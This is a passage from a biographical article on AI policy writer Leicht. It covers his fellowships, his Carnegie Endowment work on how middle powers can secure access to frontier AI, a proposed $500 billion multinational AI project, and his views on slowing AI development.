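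In 2025 he also became a fellow of the Roots of Progress Institute, an American organisation that supports writers on technological and social progress. The fellowship lasts ten weeks, according to the institute's *Applications are now open for the 2025 Roots of Progress Blog-Building Intensive*. More than 400 people applied for that year's group, the third. The institute had planned for 25 fellows and took 31, including Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Many of the others wrote about subjects such as housing, farming and medicine, so the fellowship connected Leicht with writers well outside AI safety.

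Leicht was surprised by how open American politics was to an outsider. American parties have their own favoured think tanks, he told ChinaTalk, but people in politics there will still talk to a stranger with a decent argument, while Europeans wait for the proper channels. He thought someone could spend five years writing a similar newsletter in many European countries and get less than half as far. But he also thought a foreigner can't join conversations that require a security clearance or speak to mainstream American politics as a native can.

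The subject partly explains this, since Leicht himself says that established American experts were behind on AI, which left room for newcomers. He was also writing in English, often about American companies and politics, so Germans were unlikely to be his keenest readers. The slow German route may have worked better for him than he suggests, since Germany now has a version of the institute that he and Fox proposed, however much they contributed to it. The newsletter gave him a reputation that didn't depend on an employer.

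## Work at the Carnegie Endowment

Leicht was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment by February 2026 and became a fellow in May or June. The Endowment, based in Washington, studies international affairs. He works in its Technology and International Affairs Program, which researches risks from new technology, including AI, cyberattacks and biotechnology, and suggests ways for governments and companies to handle them. The Endowment takes no positions of its own on public policy, so its researchers argue under their own names.

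It gives no date for either appointment. The earliest dated mention is a byline of 10 February 2026 in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, which calls him a visiting scholar. He probably started some weeks earlier, since such articles take time to write and edit. Broadband Breakfast (2026), an American news site, still called him a visiting scholar when it reported on a Carnegie conference on 7 May. He told the audience there that Europe's first big problem in AI was scale. By 19 June, when Reed (2026) recorded an interview with him, he was a fellow. At most think tanks a visiting scholar is a temporary guest and a fellow belongs to the regular research staff, though the Endowment doesn't say what changed in his case.

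### From buying AI to securing access

Most of his work there is about what AI middle powers should do while American and Chinese companies build the best models. In *The AI Divide*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) warned that competition between the United States and China could leave most other countries behind. According to *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, a summary of the article from the Mexican university UDLAP, a country can align with one of the two powers, play them off against each other, or pay for more technology of its own. Alignment may bring access to AI, but it reduces the country's independence.

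In his newsletter that month, Leicht advised middle powers to buy frontier AI models, arguing in *Import Imperatives* that they were "exceedingly unlikely" to build their own because they lacked the capital, energy, chips and talent. Three days after the *Foreign Affairs* piece, Carnegie published *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), which argued that middle powers could instead win the race to integrate frontier AI into their governments and economies. His co-author, Dean Ball, has advised the White House on AI.

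This strategy only works if the best models are for sale, and by May Leicht doubted that they would be. In *L’IA ne sera pas l’abondance, mais la rareté*, published in the French journal *Le Grand Continent*, Leicht (2026) called it a fundamental error to assume that American frontier AI would stay widely available. He had made much the same case in his newsletter nine days before.

One reason he gave was security. In April Anthropic offered Mythos only to a short list of companies because of the model's hacking abilities, and OpenAI then restricted a comparable model. Developers also fear distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the output of a better one. If a rival can copy a model within six months, the original developer has that long to earn back the cost.

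Compute is also scarce. An extra customer costs an ordinary software company almost nothing, but each extra user of a frontier model takes up chips that developers are already short of. Foreign governments are used to being courted as buyers, but Leicht thinks their interest in buying will no longer get them far. Falling prices don't help much either. Today's best abilities may be cheap next year, but by then a bank will need a newer model to defend itself against hackers.

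He also expected the American government to take control of access for security reasons and then use it as leverage in unrelated disputes. In June the government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's leading public model. The model returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The shutdown supported his warning about control more than his warning about leverage, because Americans lost access too.

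Leicht also mentions a recent piece for the *Washington Post* on his website, without a title or date.

### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht described his main proposal in the June interview, published in July 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. A country would let an American AI company build a large data centre on its territory and would provide land, power and permits quickly. In return, the company would promise in writing to offer its models there on the same terms as in the United States. If Anthropic released a new model to American businesses, for example, businesses in the host country would get it too.

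The company pays for the building and gains chips for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. It also spreads its risks, since American voters increasingly dislike data centres and a single government can disrupt everything inside its borders. But it can't wait four years. Leicht thinks a country that offers about a gigawatt, built within one to two years, could probably get equal access in return.

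Few countries can build that fast. *The Compute Coalition*, by his Carnegie colleagues Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that a major operator typically needs 22 months between the approval of a data centre and its first running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures are for 100 megawatts, a tenth of what Leicht has in mind, and exclude the early work of finding land and getting planning permission.

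A country with slow approvals can't easily make up for the delay with cheap electricity. In their financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. They conclude that a government able to shorten its approvals has a lot of freedom to set terms. This supports the logic of Leicht's bargain, but their timelines rule out many of the countries he wants to help. He points out elsewhere that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months in 2022, but it did so because it feared a winter without gas, and few voters will feel the same urgency about access to chatbots.

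Leicht thinks countries should negotiate with the companies before the American government. Washington tends to bring other subjects into a deal. Britain's technology agreement with the United States, for example, ran into American demands on food standards. A company with a contract and a data centre abroad also has a reason to lobby for its host. If the American government planned to restrict exports of a model, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia would ask it to exempt the countries where they had made promises. This approach reflects Leicht's years in lobbying, as he wants the host country to have an advocate that the American government already listens to.

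His own examples suggest that companies aren't much more reliable. OpenAI backed out of its part of the British plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices, and partly withdrew from a project in Norway that Microsoft took over. A host country would need a contract that makes it expensive for a company to leave. Leicht says that no deal yet includes guaranteed access, and that the Emirates struggled even to persuade Washington to let them have the chips.

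Tom Reed, the interviewer, objected that if Washington can order a company to withdraw a model, the company's promise is worth little when it matters most. *Wired* had reported that the action against Fable came partly because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company access to Mythos.

Leicht replied that Fable was irrelevant because nobody had access to it, so nobody had better access than anyone else. The bargain is meant to insure against American businesses being able to buy a model that foreign ones can't. He thinks security arguments for excluding allies will be weak in that case, since a model safe enough to sell to any American company can't be very dangerous for allies to use. For models that only selected organisations may use, he accepts that hosting data centres won't be enough. The host country's companies would also have to meet American security standards, including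 limits on their ties to China.

This answers the objection only in theory, because a government can treat foreigners worse for reasons other than security, and Leicht had written days earlier that no economic incentive truly binds the current administration. The bargain gives Washington more to lose if it discriminates against the host. That may be enough in an ordinary trade dispute, but it would probably fail in a crisis.

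*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, published by the research group Forethought, builds on Leicht's warning about access but proposes a stronger threat than he does. It argues that middle powers should be willing to side with China if the United States refuses them the AI they need for their security. Washington would take that threat seriously, but it could also conclude that these countries can't be trusted with its best models.

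### The $500 billion alternative

A country that can't rely on American models could try to build one with its allies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford proposal, had already called for such a partnership. Just after the Fable shutdown, Leicht estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that it might cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
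|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit public opposition, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying up existing AI companies in member countries | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and power grids | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

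He calls these informed guesses, and some are rougher than others. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives, they would cost less than $5 billion over four years. Corrections of that size hardly change the total, because chips make up more than half of it. According to figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, three million chips is about 30 times the number that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running in December 2025.

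The sum is large for a government but not for the industry. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* projects that five American technology companies will invest over $700 billion in 2026 alone. Leicht thinks the comparison is misleading, because those companies serve billions of users while the joint project would at first only do research. He based his estimate on the computing power that one leading American developer plans to build.

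Ideally the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea would all take part. On the first day, they would irrevocably commit their money to an organisation that works like a private AI company. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the organisation, so that ministries didn't interfere in the research.

A cheaper version would aim to stay a few months behind the Americans. Leicht rejects this. He argues that if American companies keep selling their best models, other countries can buy them and don't need a slightly worse one. If the US government blocks access to the best models, a model that is months behind doesn't close the gap, and it also becomes harder to build because its developers can no longer study the models they are trying to match. He may underrate the case where a country loses access for a few weeks and a decent substitute would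 be very useful.

"In the real world, none of this will happen," he writes. Finance ministries would have to borrow enormous sums for a product with no sure buyers. The project would also depend on American chips and, at first, on American coding agents, and Washington could cut off both. The members could threaten to withhold what American chip makers need, above all the machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. But the United States could offer one member favorable terms to leave, and he thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably not join at all. He expects the price to rise by at least $100 billion if governments take six months to agree, so any budget they approve may already be too small.

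In reply, guywj suggests in *The Future's Not Set* that the same countries first try a cheaper plan, pooling their hold over the chip supply chain to demand access to American models. Either plan needs a coalition that can survive American pressure, so it makes sense to test whether such a coalition can hold before spending $500 billion. This is a good point, although by Leicht's reckoning a failed attempt would add a great deal to the later cost. guywj also concedes that ASML has so far brought the Netherlands more American pressure than influence.

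Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he would change his mind if the access deals failed and governments wanted the project badly enough to pay for it. The deals could fail, for instance, if Washington blocked them or stopped chips from reaching data centres in allied countries. He still preferred to see whether the deals could work, but he admitted that events were moving faster than he had expected. He had thought there would be another year to set them up.

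### Advice to AI safety advocates

Leicht had already told AI safety advocates in January to take the interests of middle powers more seriously. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* describes the advocates' usual strategy as using countries such as Germany or Canada to influence American and Chinese developers, through laws like the EU's AI Act, international treaties or appeals at the United Nations.

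He thinks this strategy no longer works. Officials could once write rules for foreign technology companies with little attention from anyone senior, but AI is now too important for that. If a European rule becomes a real burden, an American company can ask its government to retaliate. He also thinks the strategy does harm, because it lets American opponents dismiss safety rules as a European import and makes advocates look willing to use their own country's influence for a global cause.

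The argument is awkward given his past at KIRA, which had lobbied for a broader AI Act and whose director had helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice. Leicht calls that chapter an effective tool but expects little enforcement once it becomes painful. He isn't sure the chapter achieved much more than California's SB 53.

He wants advocates to help middle powers cope with AI that others build. Criminals may well attack rich countries with weak defences first, and Europe's rearmament offers a chance to fund protection against AI-assisted attacks. If AI moves income from local workers to American companies, a middle power can't tax those companies as the United States can. Countries that feel they are losing everything may also do something desperate, such as cutting off supplies to the chip industry or attacking a neighbour while they have a temporary advantage.

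*Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, a Canadian reader's response, welcomed the essay for offering a way to work on AI safety other than competing for a job in the United States. Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria, replied that national interest and global safety "are not separable", because a Nigerian official who understands how AI can go wrong will protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations.

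That weakens Leicht's claim that the two kinds of work compete for people and money, but not his point about trust, because a government may still ignore advisers who seem to put the world before the country. His own view also changed a little. In the June interview he argued that middle powers with data centres and chip supplies could make a loss of control over AI less likely, since more governments would be able to stop a reckless decision. This is a form of influence over American development, though a country would first have to become useful to the Americans. He admitted that he couldn't explain every step by which a data centre in Japan would lead to a safer outcome.

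### What slowing AI down would require

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models. Three days after the news broke, Leicht and his colleague Scott Singer answered questions about it for Carnegie's blog in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). They agree that AI is advancing faster than governments can follow, and Leicht adds that it is also advancing faster than the companies' own safety measures.

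He says the companies would first have to agree on what counts as slow. They could limit what new models can do, how much compute goes into research, or what share of their resources goes to developing new models rather than running current ones. The choice matters because a company could keep to a limit on research compute and still make fast progress by using the compute better.

Leicht considers independent evaluators inside each company, with access to unreleased models, logs and internal messages, the most obvious way to check that companies keep their promises. Government agencies could also do the checking, or the companies could inspect each other. Singer notes that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI development, but that the science of verifying such promises is still young.

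Finally, the government has to support the effort. Competition law may stop rivals from agreeing to slow down, and unless the law requires them all to do so, a single company could carry on and leave the world in almost as much danger. President Trump had shown no interest, and Leicht didn't expect Congress to act in time. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Singer thinks this could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

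The piece sets out conditions for a slowdown but doesn't endorse one. In June Leicht had told 80,000 Hours that an equal slowdown would in practice affect the United States and China differently, because the United States leads in frontier models, while China is spreading AI through its economy and catching up in chip making, and a pause would give it time to do both. A fair deal would have to slow those efforts too, and he couldn't see how anyone would verify that. He had more sympathy for a ban on letting AI systems improve their successors in a fast, closed loop inside a company, because no government could follow what was happening there.

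### Writing from the outside

At the end of the June interview, Reed asked whether Leicht planned to keep writing as AI advanced. Leicht said he would if people kept reading, but he thought public writing was losing ground. Companies keep their best models and most important findings to themselves for longer, and governments treat more of the subject as secret. During the fight over SB-1047 in 2024, people argued about the bill in open essays and posts, and a good argument from a stranger could make a difference. Since then, many of those writers have taken jobs where they can't publish freely. Ball, who described that period as a "republic of letters", went to the White House.

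Leicht still sees a role for people who talk to insiders without belonging to any one company or ministry, because someone has to explain AI developments to countries that have no frontier developers. When an AI company warns a foreign government that its models will change everything, it sounds like a sales pitch, and a warning from an intelligence agency reaches only a few officials. An outside writer can make the same case in public, where others can check it. But such writers need insiders to keep talking to them, and Leicht expects insiders to share less.
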